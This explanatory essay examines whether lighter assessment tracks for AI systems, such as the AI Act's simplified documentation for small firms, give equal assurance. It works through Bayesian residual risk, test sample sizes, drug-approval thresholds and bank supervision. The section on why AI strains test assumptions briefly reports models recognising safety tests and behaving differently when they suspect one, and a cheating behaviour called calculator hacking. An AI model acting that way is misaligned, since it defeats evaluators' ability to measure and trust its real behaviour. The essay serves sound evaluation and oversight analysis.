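# Whether Lighter Assessment Tracks for AI Systems Give Equal Assurance

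## What assurance is and how an assessment can be made lighter

An assessment of an AI system checks whether the system, or the firm behind it, meets a stated requirement, which may come from a law, a technical standard or a developer's own safety policy. Thorough checks take time and money, so many regulators, standards bodies and AI developers offer a lighter, cheaper track for some firms or systems. They usually say that the lighter track covers the same requirements as the full one, or protects people equally well.

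In 2028, two hypothetical firms sell CV-screening software in the European Union. Both systems score job applicants and give a human recruiter a shortlist. The first firm has 4,000 employees and writes full technical documentation. The second has 40 and fills in a simplified form, which EU law allows for firms of its size. Neither needs an outside examiner to check its work before it sells the software. Each signs a declaration that its system meets the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, lists the eight items that such a declaration must contain, from the name of the system to the signature. None of them covers which kind of documentation the firm prepared, so an employer comparing the two declarations cannot tell from them which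 firm looked harder for faults.

### Controls, evidence and assurance

A control is a safeguard or practice that a requirement calls for. For a CV-screening system, the AI Act requires controls such as a check of the training data for bias, automatic logs, and a design that lets a person overrule the output. Evidence is anything that bears on whether a control exists and works, such as a policy document, a log, test results, or a conversation with the engineer who ran the tests. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system or organisation meets a stated requirement. The confidence must be justified because a firm can feel confident about a system that nobody has tested.

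A control's quality and the assurance about it can differ. The small firm may have tested its system with great care but written only two lines about it, so an outsider has little reason to believe the control is good, even though it is. The large firm may have 300 pages on an oversight procedure that no recruiter follows. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Ross, 2020), the catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two as functionality and assurance.

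### Coverage and depth

An assessment's coverage is the set of controls and parts of a system it examines. Its depth is how rigorously the assessor examines each control, from reading a statement about it to testing it repeatedly and independently. Computer security has used both ideas for years. NIST includes them in Special Publication 800-53A, its guide to assessing the controls in its catalogue. The guide's current revision dates from January 2022.

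The guide gives assessors three methods: examining documents and mechanisms, interviewing people, and testing. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, an online set of notes on the guide, reproduces a definition of testing as exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing the result with what ought to happen. Each method has two settings, depth and coverage. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5*, a compliance website's summary, depth sets the rigour and level of detail of the examination, interview or test, while coverage sets its scope and breadth, meaning how large a sample of the relevant documents, machines or people the assessor takes. Each setting can be basic, focused or comprehensive.

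The depth setting might apply to human oversight in the CV case as follows. At basic depth, the assessor reads the page that describes the override button and confirms that the button exists. At focused depth, the assessor also talks to several recruiters and searches a month of logs for cases where someone overruled the score. The logs may show that recruiters rarely overrule it, but not whether they should have. At comprehensive depth, the assessor repeatedly plants faulty rankings among the real ones, with different recruiters, and counts how many they catch. All three assessors can tick the same box for "human oversight", although only the third has measured whether the oversight works.

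NIST lets the organisation choose an assessment's settings, but prescribes that it first decide how much assurance it needs and then set the depth to match. The Art of Service says that assessors set the rigour and sample size according to the assurance they need, and ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, which reposts NIST's announcement, adds that risk assessments should determine how much rigour is sufficient. Pillitteri, who wrote the guide's abstract for NIST, also ties the procedures to the organisation's stated tolerance for risk. A track that sets the depth by the number of employees reverses this order. Headcount has no necessary connection to the hazard, so somebody then has to show that the resulting assurance is enough.

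### Four meanings of "equivalent"

People who call a lighter track equivalent to a full one may mean any of these:

- Equal coverage: both tracks look at the same controls.
- Equal detection: both are equally likely to catch an unsafe system. Put the other way round, they have the same miss rate, the probability that an assessment passes a system that should have failed.
- Equal confidence: a pass on either track justifies the same belief that the system is safe.
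- Equal harm: the harm to expect from the systems that pass is the same.

A track can achieve equal coverage and still fail on detection, as the example of the two CV firms shows. Both firms write something under every heading that the Act prescribes for technical documentation. Under one heading, firms must provide their testing procedures, with measures of potentially discriminatory impact and signed test reports. The large firm attaches its reports. Suppose the simplified form lets the small firm write a single sentence saying that it tested for bias and found none. An official who suspects that the software marks down applicants with career gaps can check the large firm's figures. The small firm has given no figures, so the official has to trust its statement or start an investigation.

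The other meanings also differ, as the table illustrates with invented figures. In each column, 1,000 systems go through an assessment. An "unsafe" system is one that unlawfully discriminates, and every safe system passes.

| | Large firms, full assessment | Small firms, equally sharp assessment | Systems that are seldom unsafe, lighter assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems among the 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 10 |
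| Miss rate | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that a passed system is unsafe | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Applicants each system screens in a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Applicants a year who can expect to meet an unsafe system, per passed system | about 5,200 | about 240 | about 5,000 |

The residual probability is the chance that a system is unsafe even though it passed. It depends on the miss rate and on how common unsafe systems were before assessment. In the table, assessors are equally likely to miss an unsafe system from a large firm or a small one, yet a pass gives much less assurance for the small firms. One in 41 of their passed systems is unsafe, against one in 191 for the large firms, because more of their systems were unsafe to begin with. Whether small firms really build worse systems is an open question, and if they build better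 ones, the comparison reverses.

The last column shows the strongest argument for lighter tracks. The assessor misses half of the unsafe systems, but a pass still justifies the same confidence as a pass in the full assessment, so the lighter track provides equal confidence without equal detection. This result depends on the figure of 10 in 1,000, which somebody has to know from another source before the assessment begins.

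Ranking by expected harm changes the order again. A small firm's system reaches few applicants and exposes about 240 of them a year on average, against 5,200 for a large firm's. A regulator who counts damage per product would therefore readily approve the small firms' systems. However, twenty-two such firms together expose as many people as one large firm, and an applicant assessed by a small firm's software faces nearly five times the risk of one assessed by a large firm's. "Equal protection" could refer to total harm or to the risk each applicant faces, and a track can provide the first without the second.

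### Where the savings come from

An authority can sort systems into tiers and keep the full assessment for the upper ones. It can accept shorter documents or let the firm assess itself. A firm can argue that its system is similar to one that has already passed. Testers can run fewer or cheaper tests. Auditors can spend less time and examine less of the system, much as financial auditors do when they give "limited" assurance, the lower of their two levels of confidence, instead of "reasonable" assurance. The authority can also let the product go on sale before checking it. Most of these measures can reduce the depth of an assessment without changing the list of controls, so a promise to "cover the same requirements" is easy to keep and gives the public little information. Another approach is to keep the full assessment and split its cost among several firms.

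### The EU AI Act in outline

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans practices at the top level and applies its full product requirements to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law (Annex I of the Act) already requires an outside assessment of that product. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which cover eight areas from biometrics to the administration of justice. These uses include recruitment, and the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system.

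Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. In internal control, one version of the assessment, the provider does the work alone. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own documentation against the requirements, and checks that the development process and the plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

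The other version involves a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. According to Osborne Clarke's text, a notified body may demand further evidence, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and, as a last resort, obtain access to the trained model. Both versions apply the same list of requirements, so the Act itself contains an example of equal coverage at unequal depth. Among the Annex III areas, only biometrics can require a notified body. CV screening gets internal control whatever the size of the firm, so the large firm in the example has no outside check either, and its "full" track adds only paperwork.

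A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models on which other firms build products. The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risk that stems from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the market or society. It presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against intrusion. No notified body takes part. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that gives firms following it a legal presumption of compliance.

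The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, but the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as CV screening and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators said the reason was delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had by then published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Until the others are published, neither CV firm has an official standard for how large a bias test should be, and "full documentation" is also somewhat open to interpretation.

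The same amending regulation widened the relief for smaller firms, and its drafters said this would not reduce "the level of protection" that the Act seeks to achieve. The operative text partly supports them, as shown in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the official text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Smaller firms must still supply every element of the documentation, so coverage is equal. They must also respect "the degree of rigour" that compliance requires, which sounds more like a demand about depth. Another new clause lets the Commission lift duties under the AI Act where product law already gives an "equivalent or higher level of protection". Neither "equivalent" nor "level of protection" is among the Act's seventy definitions. In ordinary use, "protection" suggests confidence or harm, but the wording does not require anyone to measure either.

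### Broad agreement on scaling scrutiny to risk

*Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), found general support for lighter checks on lower-risk systems among the companies, researchers and associations that commented on AI accountability. One commenter proposed a "baseline plus" model, with some standard of assurance for every system and further duties for the riskier ones. The engineers' association IEEE described a practice in which the rigour of verification rises with a system's integrity level. A securities industry association wanted audits to concentrate on uses such as hiring and lending. NTIA concluded that tiers help keep obligations proportionate, and noted that a regulator could base them on the risk of the use or the capability of the model.

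That agreement covers two different positions. One can favour a light check on a low-risk system because the system needs less assurance, or because the light check gives as much assurance as a heavy check would give elsewhere. The first position accepts less assurance, perhaps sensibly. Only the second requires evidence that the checks give equal assurance. Scaling checks by risk also doesn't justify scaling them by firm size. The two CV systems do the same job and belong to the same legal category. If the number of people affected counts towards risk, the reason to scrutinise the large firm more closely is its million applicants, not its 4,000 employees. Neither NTIA nor the commenters it quoted gave a figure for how much testing a regulator can give up for a given reduction in risk.

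## How much evidence a safety claim needs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much testing a regulator can give up when one group of systems is safer than another. Suppose that a share *b* of a group is unsafe before anyone assesses it, and that the assessment has a miss rate of *m*. Suppose also that there are no false alarms, so every safe system passes. Then a share *bm* of the group is unsafe and passes anyway, while a share 1 − *b* is safe and passes. The residual probability *r* is the unsafe passes divided by all the passes:

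*r* = *bm* / (*bm* + 1 − *b*)

Suppose 20% of the systems on a full track are unsafe and the assessors miss 5% of those. Out of 1,000 systems, 10 unsafe ones pass alongside 800 safe ones, so the residual probability is 10 in 810, or about 1.2%. A light track is used for a different group, in which 2% of the systems are unsafe and the assessors miss 60% of those. Out of 1,000 of these systems, 12 unsafe ones pass alongside 980 safe ones, so the residual probability is again about 1.2%. If the authority applied the light track to the first group, 120 unsafe systems would pass alongside the same 800 safe ones, and the residual probability would be about 13%.

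The odds that a system is unsafe after passing equal the odds before the assessment multiplied by the miss rate. In the example, the light track's miss rate is twelve times the full track's, but the starting odds in its group are about twelve times lower, at 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 4. A lighter test can therefore give an equal result only if the group it covers is actually safer by a matching factor, or if failures in that group do less harm.

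The estimate of *b* has to come from somewhere other than the test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes such a starting estimate as pre-study information in its draft guidance on Bayesian trials, a description that *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026) prefers to "subjective belief". The light track's own results are a poor source because a regulator who sees few failures can't tell whether the group is safe or the test misses most unsafe systems. In the example, the track fails 8 systems in every 1,000. A group with 8% unsafe systems and a test that misses 90% of them would produce the same number of failures, but the residual probability would be 7.3%. Errors in sorting systems between the tracks also raise *b* without the regulator noticing.

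### Adding the size of the harm

Let *L* be the loss that an unsafe system causes once it is in use. The expected loss from a system that has passed is *rL*. If a regulator wants to keep this under a limit *K*, the formula above gives the largest miss rate it can tolerate, for any *L* greater than *K*:

*m* ≤ ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*K* / (*L* − *K*))

The table uses an invented limit of €10,000 per passed system.

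| Loss from an unsafe system | Largest tolerable miss rate if 20% are unsafe | Largest tolerable miss rate if 2% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 44% | No test needed |
| €1 million | 4.0% | 49% |
| €10 million | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A product whose failures cost €10 million needs a fairly accurate test even if such products are rarely unsafe. If failures cost €100,000 and 2% of such products are unsafe, the expected loss is only €2,000, so the regulator could approve the product without a test.

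The number of people a system reaches affects the calculation through *L*. A limit per product is therefore less strict for a small firm's CV-screening software than for a large firm's, because it screens fewer applicants, while a limit per applicant is equally strict for both. The regulator has to choose between these limits before it can say how light the lighter track may be.

### From a miss rate to a number of trials

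An assessor can lower the miss rate by giving an unsafe system more chances to fail. For the CV software, one trial could be a pair of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and a failure could be a pair that the software scores differently. Suppose the authority calls a system unsafe if it fails in at least a share *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, such a system gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> at most. To hold that probability to 5%, the tester needs

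*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

This comes to 299 clean trials for a failure rate below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figures. As a rule of thumb, *n* is about 3 divided by *p*. The formula does not include the developer's size, so a firm with 40 employees needs the same 299 trials as a firm with 4,000 to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

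People usually report the result as "95% confidence". That means a system at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of a clean run. It doesn't mean that the system is safe with 95% probability, which also depends on *b*. With its 60% miss rate, the light track in the example would need 51 trials at the 1% limit, about five-sixths fewer than 95% confidence requires. It still gives equal assurance because its systems come from a safer group.

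Real tests also produce false alarms. A system that fails in 0.5% of trials is well within a limit of 1%, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calls the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. A tester can reduce the producer's risk without raising the consumer's risk by running more trials and allowing some failures. One failure in 473 trials supports the same claim as none in 299. False alarms also affect the public, because when fewer safe systems pass, unsafe systems make up a larger share of those that do. If the full track also failed half of the safe systems, its residual probability would double to 2.4%.

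Kaur, who studies safety tests of language models, allows for this by comparing how likely a clean run is from an acceptable model and from an unsafe one. In Kaur's main example, the acceptable model still produces harmful answers, at half the unsafe model's rate, so either model could produce a clean run. How strong the evidence must be depends on the starting odds and on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers the release 100 times worse needs 915 clean trials if the unsafe model's rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

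Kaur then compared these requirements with eight public test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. None is large enough to support a claim about a 0.1% failure rate at the usual 5% miss rate. AdvBench, a much-cited set of 520 harmful requests, would miss a model with that failure rate 59% of the time, but would miss one with a 1% failure rate only 0.5% of the time. A benchmark that is large enough to detect a common kind of harm can therefore be too small to reliably detect a rare one.

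A trial that distinguishes well between unsafe and acceptable models can replace thousands of ordinary trials. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Compare it with a benchmark whose prompts each trigger harm 0.1% of the time on an unsafe model and 0.05% of the time on an acceptable one. If the campaign fails to break a model, that result is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 benchmark prompts that trigger no harm. These rates are illustrative, and a tester would have to measure them, for example on a model already known to be unsafe. The campaign counts as one trial even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message builds on the last.

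### Why AI systems strain the assumptions

The sample-size formula assumes that trials are independent and that testers draw them from real use. AI tests often break the first assumption because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version of a request well will probably handle another well too. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the tester needs about 1,000 prompts to get as much evidence as 299 independent ones would provide.

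Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester who tries each prompt only once can miss failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% even at the setting that makes answers least random. The estimated rate was close to zero with few repeats and settled only after a moderate number. Repeating a prompt, even a thousand times, shows only how the model answers that prompt.

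Correlation also matters when assessing conventional software. In the worst case, an assessor who ignores even slight correlations between failures can end up with "dangerously optimistic reliability claims", according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that if the runs may be correlated and the evidence from before the test is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall, rather than rise, as failure-free runs accumulate.

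Software engineers have worried for decades about the second assumption, that tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a program's reliability varies considerably between users' environments, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, they show little about how well the benchmarks match real attacks.

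*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by OpenAI researchers to close the gap by starting from real conversations. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. That is good by current standards, but with a fivefold error, misbehaviour measured at 0.2% before release could have a true rate of 1%. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which the team expected in 1.7 conversations per 100,000 but found in 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate.

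Some models also recognise tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that safety tests may stop predicting a model's real behaviour if the model is sufficiently aware of them. Beam's developers search its answers for remarks about being tested, but the report adds that a lack of such remarks doesn't show that the model failed to notice. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, more trials of the same kind make the tester more confident in the false conclusion that it also behaves well in real use.

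A more basic objection is that software does not fail at random. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software failures are systematic because they follow from design faults, whereas hardware wears out at a rate engineers can measure. On this view, failure statistics suit software badly and reveal little about the faults behind the failures. Butler and Finelli agree that software doesn't wear out, but they argue that its inputs arrive unpredictably, so a program with an unchanging fault still fails in a random pattern. Their argument justifies using the sample-size formula to measure how often a system fails in a given setting. Khlaaf's point about finding the cause is still a reason to examine the design as well.

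Developers also rarely run a fixed number of trials. They look at the results as they come in, fix what they find and carry on. If they stop as soon as the results look good, the ordinary 95% confidence level no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a method that puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and the bound stays valid whenever the developer stops. It covers only new kinds of failure, so the developer still has to deal with the known ones. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier pointed out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

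### Failures too rare to test for

For very rare failures, the required number of trials becomes impractically large. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for some time without failing. If an observer has no other evidence, there is an even chance that the program will run for the same length of time again before it fails. To conclude that it has an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, a level close to what regulators expect of critical aircraft systems, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

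Butler and Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years, and a test with reasonable error rates would take about three times as long. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, while another acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

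AI systems are often easier to test extensively than flight computers, since a tester can run thousands of prompts in parallel. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing can work for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. But someone still has to judge whether each output is right, which they noted can take longer than producing it. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the most that is feasible. In that many trials, a model that gives a catastrophic answer once in 100,000 requests on average still has a 37% chance of giving none.

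Evidence gathered before a test can shorten the test, within limits. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a calculation for self-driving cars in which fairly high initial confidence could reduce the required failure-free mileage to a feasible level. For assessors who can state only part of what they believe, Salako's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates the worst-case reliability among the starting beliefs they consider possible. Littlewood and Strigini were less hopeful about claims of extreme reliability. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds from the start.

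A developer's good record provides less of this prior confidence than one might expect. If a method has produced ten successful products in ten attempts, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the eleventh will succeed is 11 in 12 by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. That may be enough for a spam filter, but for a system that could kill people, a 1-in-12 chance of falling short is so high that nearly all the evidence of safety must come from the test.

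An assessor also cannot get strong assurance simply by combining several light checks. Two checks that each miss 20% of unsafe systems would together miss only 4% if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, a well-hidden fault is hard for every assessor to find, so two light checks may miss the same systems.

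### When another test is worth its cost

Even a feasible test can cost more than it is worth. Decision theorists calculate the value of information, which is the expected benefit of learning something before deciding. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, from the value of sample information, which comes from a particular set of data. A tester should continue as long as the next test is expected to avoid a loss greater than its cost.

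Suppose that unsafe systems fail 1% of trials, safe ones never fail, an unsafe system in use causes a loss of €1 million, and each trial costs €100. A system goes on sale unless it fails a trial. If *r* is the probability that a system is unsafe given the trials it has passed so far, the next trial has a probability of *r* × 1% of catching an unsafe system and avoiding the €1 million loss. The trial is worth its €100 as long as *r* is above 1%. A system from the group with 20% unsafe gets down to that level after 320 clean trials, and one from the group with 2% unsafe after 70. In this case, the economical amount of testing gives equal confidence in both groups, although a system from the safer group needs less than a quarter as many trials.

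If an unsafe system would cause a smaller loss, testing can cost more than the loss it avoids. Suppose the system reaches a hundredth as many people, so an unsafe one causes a loss of €10,000. The first trial on the riskier group now avoids an expected loss of €20 and costs €100. No testing is worth its cost, and one system in five goes on sale unsafe. A regulator may reasonably accept this to keep small products on the market, but it can't then claim that the customers of small firms have equal assurance. Because customers bear the loss and the firm pays for the test, the firm will usually favour even less testing than the regulator would.

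Information has no value if it cannot change the decision. In the first version of the example, a perfect test would be worth up to €200,000 for a system from the riskier group, because it would keep every unsafe system off the market. If the authority collected the same results but never refused anyone, the results would prevent no losses. A short form that sometimes leads to a refusal could therefore be worth more than a long one that never does.

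### How severity changes the evidence required of drugs and devices

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) applied similar reasoning to drug approval. Under the usual rule, a drug passes if a useless one would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well in the trial. The two researchers asked what this threshold should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They assigned one amount of harm to approving a useless drug with side effects and another to rejecting a drug that works, and added the harm from the trial itself, such as patients waiting for treatment while it runs. They then chose the threshold and the number of patients that minimised the expected total harm. They measured a disease's severity by combining the deaths and disability it causes.

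*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) updated the results and put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the standard one. The best threshold for prostate cancer, which the researchers rated as far less severe because treatments exist, was 1.2% to 1.5%. In the 2015 version, the best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug had about 1,000 patients in each group, compared with 2,400 for prostate cancer. Other things being equal, trials should also be larger when more people will take the drug. The calculation did not include the size of the drug company.

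These results imply that a drug for a more severe disease needs less evidence, because refusing a drug that works would do more harm. More severe side effects raise the amount of evidence needed. When a regulator calls an AI system "high-risk", it usually means that the system itself could do serious harm, which corresponds to the side effects and so calls for more evidence. A system that detects an otherwise untreatable illness might need less evidence, because refusing it could also do serious harm. CV-screening software would need a different argument for a lower standard, since employers can sort applicants without it.

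*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to medical devices. The team, which included FDA staff and employees of device makers, replaced national health statistics with a survey of how much risk heart failure patients would accept in return for longer life or better functioning. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best threshold was 3.2%, close to the standard 2.5%. It could fall below 2.5% for riskier devices or more cautious patients. A similar survey could measure how job applicants weigh a faster reply against a higher chance of unfair rejection.

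All these thresholds depend on debatable inputs. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that every drug's side effects were equally harmful and that each drug had even odds of working. They kept those odds fixed at every threshold, although companies might submit weaker drugs if approval became easier. AI regulators face the same problem with *b*, because the prospect of a serious inspection may deter some firms from offering unsafe systems. Still, users of the method must state how bad each kind of mistake would be, which most lighter tracks for AI leave unstated.

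### Testing whether two tracks are equivalent

A regulator could test a claim of equivalence by experiment. Suppose it takes 40 systems with known faults and sends 20 through each track. The full track misses one and the light track misses four. A standard significance test finds no significant difference, since a gap this large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the tracks were equally good. But the experiment is too small to show whether the tracks are equivalent. The observed miss rates are 5% and 20%, and the data are compatible with anything from a slightly better light track to one that misses over 30 percentage points more.

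Small studies are the most likely to find "no significant difference", so treating that result as proof of equivalence rewards testers for doing little work. Kaur's figures show that when one model produces harmful answers in 1% of trials and another in 0.5%, a comparison with 520 prompts detects the difference only 22.6% of the time. The rest of the time, the tester would find no significant difference even though one model gives harmful answers twice as often. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

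Medical researchers handle the problem with non-inferiority trials. Montazerhodjat and Lo describe these as tests of whether a treatment has similar benefits to the standard one but milder side effects. A lighter track is meant to give similar assurance at lower cost. Before the trial, the researchers state a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. They assume that the new treatment is worse by at least that margin, and they reject this assumption only if the whole confidence interval for the shortfall lies below the margin. A small study with a wide confidence interval therefore fails to establish the claim. A very large study can find a significant difference and still establish non-inferiority, if the difference is real but smaller than the margin.

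The margin should follow from the harm the regulator will accept. In the example at the start of this section, the full track has a miss rate of 5% and leaves a residual probability of 1.2%. If the regulator would accept 2%, the formula gives a maximum miss rate of about 8% in the same group, so the margin is 3 percentage points. To show that a lighter track stays within that margin, the regulator would need to send about 650 faulty systems through each track, even if the tracks were equally good. This figure assumes the usual error rates of 5% for a false claim of non-inferiority and 20% for missing a true one. The regulator would need fewer systems if it sent the same ones through both tracks and the tracks tended to miss the same ones. For many kinds of AI system the regulator would have to plant the faults itself, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

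That experiment tests whether the two tracks detect unsafe systems equally well. A light track that relies on receiving a safer group of systems would fail it and needs a different test, which compares the share of passed systems on each track that later turn out to be unsafe. If the true share is 1.2% on both tracks and the margin is one percentage point, the regulator has to follow about 1,470 passed systems from each track for long enough to find the unsafe ones that the assessors missed.

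## Deciding which systems get the lighter track

To limit a lighter track to safer or less harmful systems, an authority has to sort systems before they are tested. It doesn't yet know which ones are unsafe, so it uses an observable proxy for risk: the size of the firm, the use the firm declares, the score on a questionnaire, or a technical measure such as the computation used in training. These proxies fail in different ways.

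### The size of the firm

The amended AI Act lets small mid-caps as well as SMEs use the simplified documentation form. Eligibility depends on measures such as staff numbers and turnover, which are easy to check. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the upper limit as fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the extension on cost grounds, since small mid-caps face "challenges similar to SMEs in relation to administrative burden".

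A firm's size indicates what it can afford to pay for an assessment, but not how much harm its system can do, because software costs almost nothing to copy. When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, WhatsApp had 55 employees and about 450 million users. The 40-person firm that sells CV-screening software could sign up 1,000 employers with 2,000 applicants each. It would then screen two million people a year, twice as many as its 4,000-person competitor, and could still fill in the simplified form.

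Most small firms probably have fewer users than large ones, and many probably sell simpler products. This supports size thresholds, since a smaller expected loss justifies a less sensitive test. But the exceptions can account for most of the people affected. Suppose 99 small firms screen 10,000 applicants each and one screens two million. That one firm handles two-thirds of the applicants, yet a headcount rule gives it the same relief as the other 99. If the relief is meant for systems that affect few people, the authority could ask for the number of users instead of the number of employees.

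The argument from simplicity has a similar weakness. A truly simple system takes little work to document fully, so it needs a lighter track less. And a small firm's product may only look simple. Ten people can build a recruitment assistant on another company's language model with a few thousand lines of code, but its behaviour will be as hard to predict as the underlying model's.

### When a firm outgrows its category

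Bank supervisors also sort by size, but they measure it in assets, which are a better guide to the damage a bank's failure could do than headcount is to the damage from software. In 2018 the US Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying stricter federal standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve apply them selectively to banks above $100 billion. The Fed's 2019 rules then divided large banks into four categories and eased the requirements for most of those under $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

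The Fed's own inquiry, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), describes supervision that lagged behind the bank's growth. The Fed's team for large banks took over only in 2021, because the rules used average assets over four quarters. In its first examination of liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back, the team found six weaknesses. Transition periods delayed other requirements, and the bank would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024. The review estimated that under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

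The looser thresholds may not have caused the failure. The review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that the new rules, and the less assertive supervision that came with them, had impeded oversight, but that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank. Michelle Bowman, a member of the Fed's Board, objected in a June 2023 speech that the review was rushed and relied on a limited number of unattributed interviews. The full track might also have missed the main problem, because the bank's bonds lost value when interest rates rose, while the Fed's 2022 stress test assumed a deep recession with very low rates. Part of the trouble was that nobody made the bank fix the problems supervisors had already found. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

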